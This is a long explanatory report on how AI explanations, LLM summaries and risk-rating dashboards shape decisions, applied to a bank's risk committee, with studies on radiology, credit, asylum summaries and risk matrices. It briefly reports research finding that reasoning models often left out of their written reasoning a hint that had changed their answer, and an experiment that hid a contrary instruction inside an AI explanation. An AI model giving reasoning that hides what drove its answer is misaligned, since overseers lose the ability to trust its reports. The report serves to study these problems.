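### Faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what led the AI to its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether people find the explanation coherent and understandable, and from utility, which is whether it helps them reach a goal such as a more accurate decision. An explanation that cites falling rents can be plausible even if the model raised its estimate because of the developer's postcode.

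Researchers cannot easily tell from an LLM's inner workings why it gave an answer, so they plant a cause and check whether the LLM's explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions, then read the model's written reasoning in cases where the hint had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint that had changed it. Similarly, a covering note about the lending team's hope of keeping a client could influence an LLM's recommendation without being mentioned in its explanation.

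Both models date from early 2025, so their rates may not hold for current models. The test detects only whether a model left out one cause, so the reasons it did give may still have played some part in its answer. The 2026 thesis on varied explanations includes a framework for testing whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable.

An LLM's explanation of a statistical model of default often starts from SHAP or a similar method. These methods only approximate the model's reasoning and can disagree about the same prediction, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* The LLM can also add its own mistakes. In the dermatology experiments, GPT-4V had to justify another model's diagnosis without knowing how that model had reached it, so its justification could have matched that model's actual reasons only by chance.

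Faithfulness is also not enough to expose an error. The explanations of forecasts based on falsified electricity figures were faithful but still misled the LLMs that read them.

### Telling good grounds from bad

Baer and colleagues tested how accurate an explanation must be for people to learn from it. They showed 200 graduates wavy lines that looked like share-price charts and told them that an AI sorted the lines into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line held a peak or a dip. The researchers highlighted the stretch that supposedly mattered, placing the highlighting so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

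Participants correctly predicted 69% of the answers when the highlighting was fully correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy fell to 62.5% when the highlighting was 85% correct, 54% when it was 70% correct and 52.5% when it was 55% correct. An explanation that was 70% correct was therefore almost useless for predicting answers, yet 40% of the people who had it agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

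Even perfect highlighting helped only some people. Of the 51 who had it, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers, and many of the others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern that the AI used. The task was deliberately abstract, so participants couldn't draw on prior knowledge, whereas a director knows something about rents. The simulated AI was also always right. The experiment shows how hard it can be to learn a model's rule from an explanation, and a reader has to learn the rule before she can object to it.

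Experts should find this easier, and a radiology experiment seems to show that they do. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans, and asked them to type a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice, including any mistakes, in one of three formats.

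| GPT-4's advice | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no reasoning | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, with a short reason for each | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

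Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points (*p* = 0.04). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow GPT-4 and when to overrule it.

The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed far fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw a ranked list, but about as many as those who saw a diagnosis with hardly any reasoning. The step-by-step group also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason in steps. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference. But when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. They note that this also removed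 the cases in which the advice could have made the most difference.

Errors in the explanation did not make the radiologists less likely to follow a correct diagnosis either. When the step-by-step diagnosis was right, they followed it 94% of the time if the explanation contained errors and 91% if it did not. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the argument. That would be sensible, and it fits the primary care physicians' resistance to wrong explanations in the dermatology study, but it would mean that the experts relied mainly on their own knowledge.

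#### Two kinds of error in a credit decision

The largest experiment on this question is also the closest to banking. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, asked 8,860 adults to imagine that they were applying for credit. Each saw five applicants' profiles and an algorithm's decision on each, and chose whether to accept or challenge it. They earned money for right answers. Two of the decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals, each with a different cause:

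- The algorithm had used wrong data. It recorded a debt collection account that, according to the profile, did not exist.
- It had relied on a single fact, a debt collection account, and ignored the applicant's £180,000 income and low use of credit.
- It had failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Everyone received some explanation. The comparison group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, but not how it used them. A second group saw only the factors the algorithm considered, with the importance and direction of each. A third also saw where the data came from and how the applicant compared with past ones, and a fourth saw all of this plus the exact decision rule. The table gives the comparison group's results and how far each other group differed from them, in percentage points.

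| | List of all data | Factors used | Factors, sources and averages | The same plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Caught the reliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Caught the missing facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Explaining the algorithm's logic made people slightly better at spotting bad data but considerably worse at spotting bad logic, while more of them felt able to challenge a decision. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether it made sense. In support of this, the share of people who noticed that the algorithm relied on one fact fell from 71% to 59% when the rule was added to an otherwise identical explanation.

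The gap may also exist because the comparison group's list included data that the algorithm had not considered, which could have drawn their attention to the high incomes. The other explanations left such data out. The researchers also defined a wrong refusal by their own simplified model of who falls behind on payments, so someone who thought a debt collection account was reason enough to refuse lost a mark for a defensible view. Whether data was wrong did not depend on opinion in this way, since anyone could compare the explanation with the profile.

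For a risk committee, errors in a model's logic are more serious than errors in its data. A wrong rent figure distorts one developer's rating, but giving rents too much weight distorts every rating in the portfolio. An explanation that lists rents as the main factor may help a member notice that the figure is out of date, but may also lead her to accept that rents should determine the rating.

### The cost of checking

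People caught the wrong data easily because they had something to check it against. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the AI's answer. Describing how the AI reasoned is not enough. For example, finding the way out of a maze may take minutes, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can trace the line in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the features of the maze that most influenced the AI would not help them check the route.

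Fok and Weld add that most decisions do not allow such a check, whatever the explanation. Nothing in the board pack can confirm that a developer has a one-in-four chance of default. The committee can check the rents, leases and valuation date, but has to judge for itself what they imply.

#### A paragraph and a clause

Suppose the developer already has a £20 million credit limit, and the AI recommends cutting it to £16.25 million. The recommendation is based on a covenant, a condition the borrower accepted in the loan agreement.

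One version of the pack explains the cut in a fluent paragraph: rents have weakened, the properties have lost value, and a lower limit would bring the borrowing back within the terms of the agreement. The other has a single line, "65% of property value, clause 14.2", with links to the clause and the valuation.

A member who follows the links reads that borrowing may not exceed 65% of the latest *independent* valuation. The AI correctly calculated 65% of £25 million as £16.25 million, but £25 million is the bank's own estimate. The independent valuer put the properties at £30 million, so the limit should be £19.5 million. She needs perhaps five minutes to find the error. A member with only the paragraph would have to search a long loan agreement for the clause, with no particular reason to suspect a mistake.

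Both explanations are faithful, because the AI did apply the covenant to a lower property value, but only the link makes the error easy to find. The link would be useful even if the AI had reached its figure some other way and attached the clause afterwards, because the reader could still check what the clause says. An explanation that the reader can check against an outside record is therefore more useful for catching an error in a single decision than a faithful one that she can't check. Faithfulness matters more when the committee wants to know how the model will treat the next borrower.

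The link shows the most the developer can borrow under the covenant, but not whether the bank would be wise to lend that much. If the bank waived the clause in a letter last year, the link will not lead the member to that letter.

#### When attention is costly

Tamer Boyacı, Caner Canyakmaz and Francis de Véricourt modelled this kind of accurate but incomplete help in *Human and Machine* (2024). In their model, a person has to judge whether a case is good or bad. She can learn more by paying attention, but that takes effort, so she stops when further certainty is no longer worth it. A machine gives her part of the answer, which is always accurate and takes no effort to absorb. The paper shows that the machine always makes her decisions more accurate overall, but can still make her commit one type of error more often.

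In a hypothetical example, a committee member reviews 300 loans. A loan is sound only if it meets its covenants and has reliable tenants. Of the 300, 150 meet their covenants, and 90 of those also have reliable tenants. She reads about each loan until she is 80% sure whether it is sound, and without AI she has to judge both conditions from the papers. If an AI shows her which loans break their covenants, she can refuse those immediately and read only about the tenants of the other 150.

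| | Without the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound loans approved | 10 | 20 |
| Sound loans refused | 50 | 10 |
| Right decisions | 240 (80%) | 270 (90%) |

The machine halves her total errors but doubles the number of bad loans she approves. Only 30% of all the loans are sound, so without the machine she is sceptical and approves few. Among loans that pass the covenant check, 60% are sound, so she approves many more on the same standard of proof. The example assumes that approving a bad loan costs the bank as much as losing a customer by rejecting a sound one. If a bad loan costs ten times as much, she should demand far more certainty before approving, and the bank would lose money by using the machine if her standard of proof stayed the same.

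Boyacı and colleagues also found that accurate help can make people work harder, particularly when they are short of time. Suppose the member in the example were so busy that she settled for being 70% sure. Without the machine, she would refuse every loan unread, because 70% of them are unsound. If the machine showed that a loan had passed the covenant check, she would have a reason to read the remaining papers. This prediction is more hopeful than that of Dell'Acqua's model, in which a better AI leads people to stop checking.

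The two models differ because Boyacı's machine never makes a mistake. The person using it doesn't need to check its work and can give all their attention to what it leaves open. A link to the right clause comes fairly close to this, but an LLM's paragraph may be wrong and takes effort to read.

### Whether readers check

Even an easy check catches no errors if the committee member does not make it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* is one of the few studies that directly measure where people look. Sixteen hospital staff, most of them ward managers who draw up shift plans, wore eye-tracking glasses while they accepted or declined six suggested changes to a plan. With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 19% to 24%, and the share spent on the plan itself fell from 71% to 64%. Staff accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions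 with or without explanations.

The researchers think that the explanation replaced the staff's own checking and served mainly to reassure them. This is plausible because the explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and contained almost nothing to verify. But the researchers did not measure whether people caught bad suggestions. A manager who knows why the system suggests moving a nurse may also need less time to find the relevant shift.

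*Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a fact-checking experiment. Non-experts judged claims and an AI's verdicts on them, and could easily open the evidence behind each verdict. They relied on the evidence throughout, whether the AI was right or wrong and however certain it sounded. When they also had a written explanation, they opened the evidence less often, but went back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

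This is reasonable as long as bad explanations look bad. But the paragraph about the developer's credit limit is clear and sensible, and nothing in it suggests that the AI used the wrong valuation. The readers in Warren's experiment were also there to judge whether claims were true. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, where people were learning about a topic, readers who had a summary seldom followed its links. A committee member who reads the pack to learn from it before the meeting may behave more like Melumad and Yun's readers.

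People also check less when the AI agrees with them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a second decision. They spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on it.

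The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction, although they passed an ordinary attention test in the closing questionnaire. The AI had agreed with all of them on that case, which was the easiest of the set, and Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. The result still shows how little of an explanation people may read when they see no reason to doubt the answer. A committee member who already wants to cut the developer's limit likewise has little reason to open clause 14.2.

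When the AI disagreed with them, people read for longer but were not very good at telling whether it was right. They switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who saw written explanations switched 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the explanations persuaded them almost regardless of whether the AI was right.

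#### Choosing not to know

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that some people avoid explanations on purpose, unlike the readers discussed so far, who did not check because they were hurried, satisfied or unsuspecting. Participants acted as loan officers and decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. For each pair of unemployed borrowers, an AI rated one low risk and the other high risk. Participants could fund only the low-risk borrower or approve both loans, and could first ask to see the AI's predictions and explanations. The main sample was 2,512 people, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026).

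*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, those whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the predictions and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations. This gap in avoidance was greatest when participants knew the explanation might reveal the use of race or gender, and it almost disappeared when Chan replaced those details with arbitrary ones.

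Participants who avoided the explanations seem to have suspected what they would find and preferred not to know. When an explanation showed participants that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating, they became 7.4 points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally.

A risk committee seldom compares individuals' race or gender, but its members can have other reasons to avoid an awkward explanation. If the bank needs the developer's loan to meet its profit target, the committee will welcome a low risk rating, and an explanation might show that the rating rests on a valuation nobody believes. The pressure to avoid the explanation may be weaker than in Chan's experiment, because directors are seldom paid per loan and their colleagues can see whether they ask for it. It may also be stronger, because a director who has read the explanation can no longer say she did not know about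 the problem.

Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict and found that people also misjudge when an explanation would be useful. An AI had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this employment gap was the reason. The researchers then told them that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the rating, the rating was probably too harsh. Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the logic.

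The directors best placed to catch an error may also skip the explanation. Suppose a former head of lending knows that the developer's one late payment resulted from a fault in the bank's own systems. She should ask whether the late payment drove the rating, because only she can tell that it should not have. But if she behaves like Chan's participants, she will feel that she already knows the story and won't read the explanation.

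## What AI summaries leave out and change

When an AI explains an answer, such as refusing a developer's loan, a committee member can dispute its reasons. A summary determines which facts she sees, even though it recommends no decision. If it omits the developer's late payments, she will not know to question them.

### Four faults

Suppose that page 190 of the pack contains this paragraph:

> In March we reviewed eleven developers. Three were more than 30 days late with a payment. Two of them have since paid. The third owes £14 million and has asked to defer interest until September. We estimate that the other ten could absorb a 10% fall in rents. We did not test a larger fall.

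The table shows four faults that an AI summary of this paragraph could have.

| Fault | What the summary might contain | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Three of eleven developers were late with a payment in March, and two have since paid." | The request to defer interest is missing. |
| Changed emphasis | "Ten of eleven developers could absorb a 10% fall in rents, and two late payers have caught up. One other, which owes £14 million, has asked to defer interest." | Every fact is right, but the warning has become an afterthought. |
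| Overgeneralisation | "The bank's developers can absorb a fall in rents." | Ten developers and a 10% fall have become all developers and any fall. |
| Invention | "The third developer has agreed a repayment plan." | The paragraph mentions no such plan. |

Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is a fault only if the missing fact could change what the committee decides or asks. Emphasis is harder to judge because a risk officer and a lending manager could honestly disagree about which sentence should come first.

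A member can catch the overgeneralisation or the invention by comparing one sentence with page 190. Links to the source make this quick, as they did with the covenant on the developer's credit limit. But if the summary leaves out the whole paragraph on page 190, it won't link to that page, and she will have no reason to look there.

### When a summary can help

In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. If someone can produce source B from source A alone, by dropping details or adding random errors, then nobody who makes full use of the information can expect to do better with B than with A on any decision.

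A member who has read and understood all 220 pages of the board pack could write a summary of it herself, so a summary written only from the pack can't lead her to any decision that isn't already open to her. An LLM might also add something it learned in training, such as how past property slumps unfolded. That could help her, but it would be information from outside the pack.

Blackwell's result does not account for the effort of reading, which is why directors want summaries. Suppose one paragraph in the 220-page pack should change a director's vote. If she reads a random third of the pages, she has a one-in-three chance of seeing it. If a summary has a 70% chance of keeping that paragraph, she is more likely to see it by reading the summary, as long as she would otherwise read less than 70% of the pack, or 154 pages.

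She can also read both the summary and a random third of the pack. She then misses the paragraph only if it is in neither, so her chance of seeing it is 1 − 0.3 × 2/3, or 80%. That is a large gain for a director who would otherwise have read only a third of the pack. A director who would otherwise have read 80% of it has the same chance as before and saves time, but if she reads less than a third, her chance is lower than it was without the summary.

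These figures are invented, and real ones could be less favourable to the summary. The summary may also soften the warnings it keeps. If it softened one in five of them, the 0.7 would fall to 0.56. The 80% also assumes that the summary and the director miss different things. If both favour the front of the pack, both will tend to miss what is in the appendix.

The pack already summarises what the business units know. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper on AI in asylum cases by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, criticises an official search tool for producing "summaries of summaries". If management's report has a 70% chance of including a warning, and an AI summary of the report has a 70% chance of keeping it, a director who reads only the summary has a 49% chance of seeing the warning (0.7 × 0.7). That is still better than reading a third of the report,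 which would give her a 23% chance (0.7 × 1/3).

### How accurate are AI summaries?

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested for overgeneralisation by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten LLMs with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one trial found that set weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. An LLM's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option".

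The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, and how many of the summaries did. Some models received both a plain request for a summary and one that told them not to introduce inaccuracies.

| | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
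| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy backfired with three of the four models in the table that received both requests. Across all the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested this way, the request nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. They can only speculate about the reason, but a bank should test such an instruction before relying on it. Minimizing the randomness of the output cut the odds by 76%, though many chatbots don't let users change that setting.

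Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about as many broad conclusions as ChatGPT-4.5, whose summaries did differ significantly. The difference between the models at the top and bottom of the table is better supported than the order of those in the middle.

The test was also strict. It counted a summary as broader than the abstract if it said that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers instead of "was associated". Few directors would decide differently because of a change of tense, but they might if a summary changed "ten developers could absorb a 10% fall" to "developers can absorb a fall".

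Human summaries did better. LLM summaries of 100 full medical articles had nearly five times the odds of a broad conclusion compared with summaries experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. But those experts had little reason to exaggerate. Managers who summarise their own results for a board do have a reason, so a careful LLM could still improve on their summaries.

An older trial also favoured people. In early 2024, Amazon tested AI summaries for ASIC, the Australian regulator that brought the Star case, using submissions to an inquiry. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* quotes the news site Crikey, which reported that AI did worse than humans "in every way". Ten ASIC staff summarised the same submissions, and reviewers who did not know that AI was involved gave the staff 81% and the AI 47%. The model was Llama 2, released in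 2023, so the scores are now of historical interest only, but the marking scheme is still useful. Reviewers checked whether each summary included what ASIC needed to know, which was recommendations and any references to ASIC or to regulation. A risk committee could likewise judge a summary by whether it includes breaches of limits and overdue payments, which general tests of accuracy do not measure.

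There is little evidence on the models of 2026. Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025. Most of the newer models they tried overgeneralised more than older ones, but that trend may not have continued. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, mentions his own test of four chatbots on health questions in October 2026, in which the errors had gone but the omissions remained. His test was informal and covered answers rather than summaries. If summaries follow the same pattern, their remaining faults will be omissions, which a reader cannot see on the page, and a run of error-free summaries will give her less reason to look for them.

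### How changed emphasis affects readers

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) compared the tone of texts with the tone of their LLM summaries. The tone changed in 26% of cases, averaged across the models tested. In 10%, the summary gave more weight to the earlier parts of the text. This is a problem when a committee's reading pack puts awkward details in an appendix, because the summary may give them too little weight.

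In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), the researchers measured these changes by having another LLM label each text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and counting every mismatch. Most mismatches were to or from neutral. Among product reviews, only about 1% to 2% went from negative to positive.

Some mismatches may have been improvements. One buyer praised a tablet at length, then complained about its storage, speakers and battery and said they were returning it. The LLM's summary kept a little of the praise and ended with the return. The label changed from neutral to negative, but someone deciding whether to buy the tablet would probably find the summary fair.

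The researchers also tested whether such changes affect readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or LLM summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, and those who read the originals in 52%. The gap is 32 percentage points, although the university describes it as "32% more likely".

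The researchers chose examples with extreme changes of tone, so this is close to a worst case. If only two summaries in a hundred changed the tone that much, the average effect on purchases would be under one percentage point. An average is less useful to a committee, which may make only one decision a year on its largest borrower. The models were also small or old. Nobody checked whether the products were worth buying, so the experiment shows that summaries changed people's choices but not that they made those choices worse.

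In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of emphasis from that of information more clearly. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone given the same topic saw the same twelve results: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some people saw only the results, while others also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary contained only information from the results.

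People then rated the product or practice on a six-point scale. Those who saw the favourable summary rated it 0.38 points higher than people who saw no summary, and those who saw the unfavourable one rated it 0.40 points lower. The two groups' ratings therefore differed by more than three quarters of a point, although both groups saw the same twelve results. Unfavourable summaries also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while favourable ones had no clear effect on either. A summary at the top of the page influenced ratings more than one in the middle, but it did not have a greater effect on intentions or policy support.

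Favourable summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic. A director from retail may similarly be easier to reassure about property lending than a former head of lending. But the participants browsed for only a few minutes and could not click on the results, and the summaries were deliberately one-sided. An ordinary summary would usually be more balanced. A manager who asked an LLM to "bring out the strengths of the portfolio" would still be giving the board a one-sided summary, even if every fact in it were correct.

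### The Home Office asylum pilots

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, tested AI summaries on real asylum decisions in two pilots between May and December 2024, described in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One pilot tested a tool that used an LLM to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other tested a tool that searched the department's notes on conditions in claimants' countries and summarised the relevant parts. In each pilot, officials who decide claims used the tool while a comparison group worked without it.

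| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Confidence in the output | 23% not fully confident | 79% confident, 5% not confident |
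| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the review time, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it. Of the 37 minutes saved with the search tool, about 12 were saved before the interview and 25 while decision-makers wrote the decision. These savings are estimates, because the Home Office chose units that were available rather than assigning people at random, and decision-makers recorded their own times.

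Technical specialists checked all the interview summaries before anyone used them. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without AI. The pilot therefore tested only summaries that had passed this check, and the 23 minutes don't include the time specialists spent on it. When a director pastes the pack into a chatbot, no specialist removes inaccurate or incomplete summaries first.

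In the survey, 77% of users felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% felt that it gave them the right amount of information. The survey had only 26 responses, so the 23% who were not fully confident were six people. Some interviewees complained that the summary did not show where in the transcript its facts came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple, so a decision-maker who doubted a sentence had to search up to 50 pages for its source.

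#### What the pilots measured about decisions

Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group using the department's usual quality process. A similar share met the standard in both groups, and none of the recorded reasons for failing a decision concerned the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tools had neither improved nor harmed decision quality.

The evaluation does not give the number of decisions sampled or the shares that passed, and the pilot of interview summaries was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In 2024, internal checks found that 52% of asylum decisions met the department's own standards, according to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*. With a pass rate near one half, even a review of all 429 cases logged in the pilot could have shown a difference of about 11 percentage points by chance, and a sample would have been less precise.

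The pilot also left out the cases that matter most for a risk committee, because specialists had removed the faulty summaries. It therefore could not show whether decision-makers would have noticed the faults or followed them. When the department asked about over-reliance in interviews, nobody felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. But people misled by an omission do not know that anything is missing, so they could not have reported it.

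Unlike directors, decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, as the minister Alex Norris (2026) told Parliament in *Asylum*. If they do, Blackwell's result applies, and a summary can at most save them time. Illingworth doubts even that. The 23 minutes saved would have been spent reviewing the transcript, so he argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript.

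This is probably too strong. A reader who already knows the outline of a story can read 50 pages faster without skipping any, and users said the summary reminded them what the claim was about. But a third of the time is a lot to save without skipping anything. The Home Office could have tested whether decision-makers skipped parts of the transcript by asking them about a fact that was in it but not in the summary.

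#### The rollout in 2026

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the search tool went to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. The group campaigns for the department to suspend both tools, but its figures come from ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. The group says both tools use GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

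Specialists no longer screen every summary. Between April and July 2026 they checked 203, and 22% failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. They then rechecked 56 summaries, and 30 failed again, or 15% of the original sample. Open Rights Group estimates that the Home Office processed about 70,000 cases in those months, so the specialists would have checked roughly three in every thousand.

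Both failure rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but that doesn't prove the tool got worse, because the specialists may have applied different standards. According to the Home Office's description of its marking form, which Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if it does not help a reader find their way around the case, or if it scores two or below for factual consistency. The consistency score should catch inventions and many overgeneralisations. The form also scores relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail for a low relevance score. A serious omission makes a summary fail only if the specialist also judges the summary unhelpful as a guide to the case, so the published failure rates may understate omissions, the fault that readers are least able to detect.

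Decision-makers rarely report bad summaries. The inbox for doing so received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth, who points out that any voluntary channel misses most problems. But even if Open Rights Group had overestimated the number of cases tenfold, a 15% failure rate would still mean about a thousand faulty summaries. Some decision-makers presumably noticed a fault, relied on the transcript and told nobody. Others may not have noticed, and the seven reports are not enough to tell how many were in each group.

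The time savings do not show up in the department's overall output either. Open Rights Group calculates that the department has made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Staffing and the mix of claims also affect that number, so the fall is not evidence that the summaries slowed anyone down. But it does show that minutes saved on one task are a poor guide to how a whole process performs.

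The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). If those evaluations again exclude faulty summaries before measuring the results, they will be of little use for judging how summaries affect directors. A director has no duty to read every page and usually has no specialist to screen the summary. She therefore has more to gain from a good summary than an asylum decision-maker does, but is less likely to notice when one is faulty.

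## Dashboards, risk ratings and the step from information to action

A summary might reduce page 190 to two sentences, but a dashboard reduces everything the bank knows about its property lending to a few numbers and a colour.

### From an event to a colour

Staff condense loan information for the dashboard in several steps, and each step loses some of it. Say a developer cannot pay its interest in March. If a lending manager agrees to defer the interest before it falls due, the payment is not late and the system records no problem. Otherwise, once the payment is more than 30 days overdue, the risk department adds the loan to an indicator, such as the share of property lending that is more than 30 days late. The indicator doesn't show who is late or why, so a failing developer counts the same as a healthy one that is disputing an invoice.

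The department then compares the indicator with thresholds, perhaps amber at 5% and red at 10%. A rise from 1% to 4.9% leaves the light green even though late payments have grown nearly fivefold, while a rise from 4.9% to 5.1% turns it amber.

Finally, the department may merge late payments, rents and several other indicators into one colour for all property lending. Taking the average can hide one red among five greens. If the department uses the worst colour instead, the page may be red every quarter, and members will learn to ignore it.

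A committee that oversees hundreds of loans still needs a way to choose which to discuss, and colour ratings provide one if they flag the right loans.

### When the colours get the order wrong

Many dashboards take their colours from a risk matrix, a grid with the likelihood of an event on one side and its severity on the other. Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, and the example below follows his argument with invented figures. A chance of default is high if it is above 10%, and a loss is high if it is above £50 million. A loan is green if neither is high, amber if one is and red if both are. Its expected loss is the chance of default multiplied by the loss.

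| Loan | Chance of default | Loss on default | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | £65 million | Amber | £1.3 million |
| B | 8% | £35 million | Green | £2.8 million |
| C | 12% | £15 million | Amber | £1.8 million |
| D | 1% | £1 million | Green | £10,000 |

A member who looks only at the amber loans will study A and C and skip B, which is green but has the largest expected loss of the four. C is rated above B even though B has both a larger possible loss and a larger expected loss. She could defend putting A first, because a £65 million loss might threaten the bank in a way that a £35 million loss would not. B also has the same colour as D, although its expected loss is 280 times as large, a fault that Cox calls range compression.

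Among loans A, B and C, the loss on default falls by £5 million for each extra percentage point in the probability of default. For any loan that fits this pattern, green means an expected loss of £2.5 million or more and amber means less, so the matrix puts every pair of green and amber loans in the wrong order. A committee member would do better to pick loans at random, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of Cox's proof.

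The pattern is realistic because small losses are often frequent and large ones rare, although real portfolios follow it less neatly and a grid with more boxes makes fewer gross errors than this one. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing risk matrices with measured quantities and probability distributions. This is easy for loans, because the bank already estimates the chance of default and the likely loss and could print both next to the colour rating. It is harder for cyber attacks, where a precise-looking probability may have no better basis than a rating of "medium".

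#### Matrices in the oil industry

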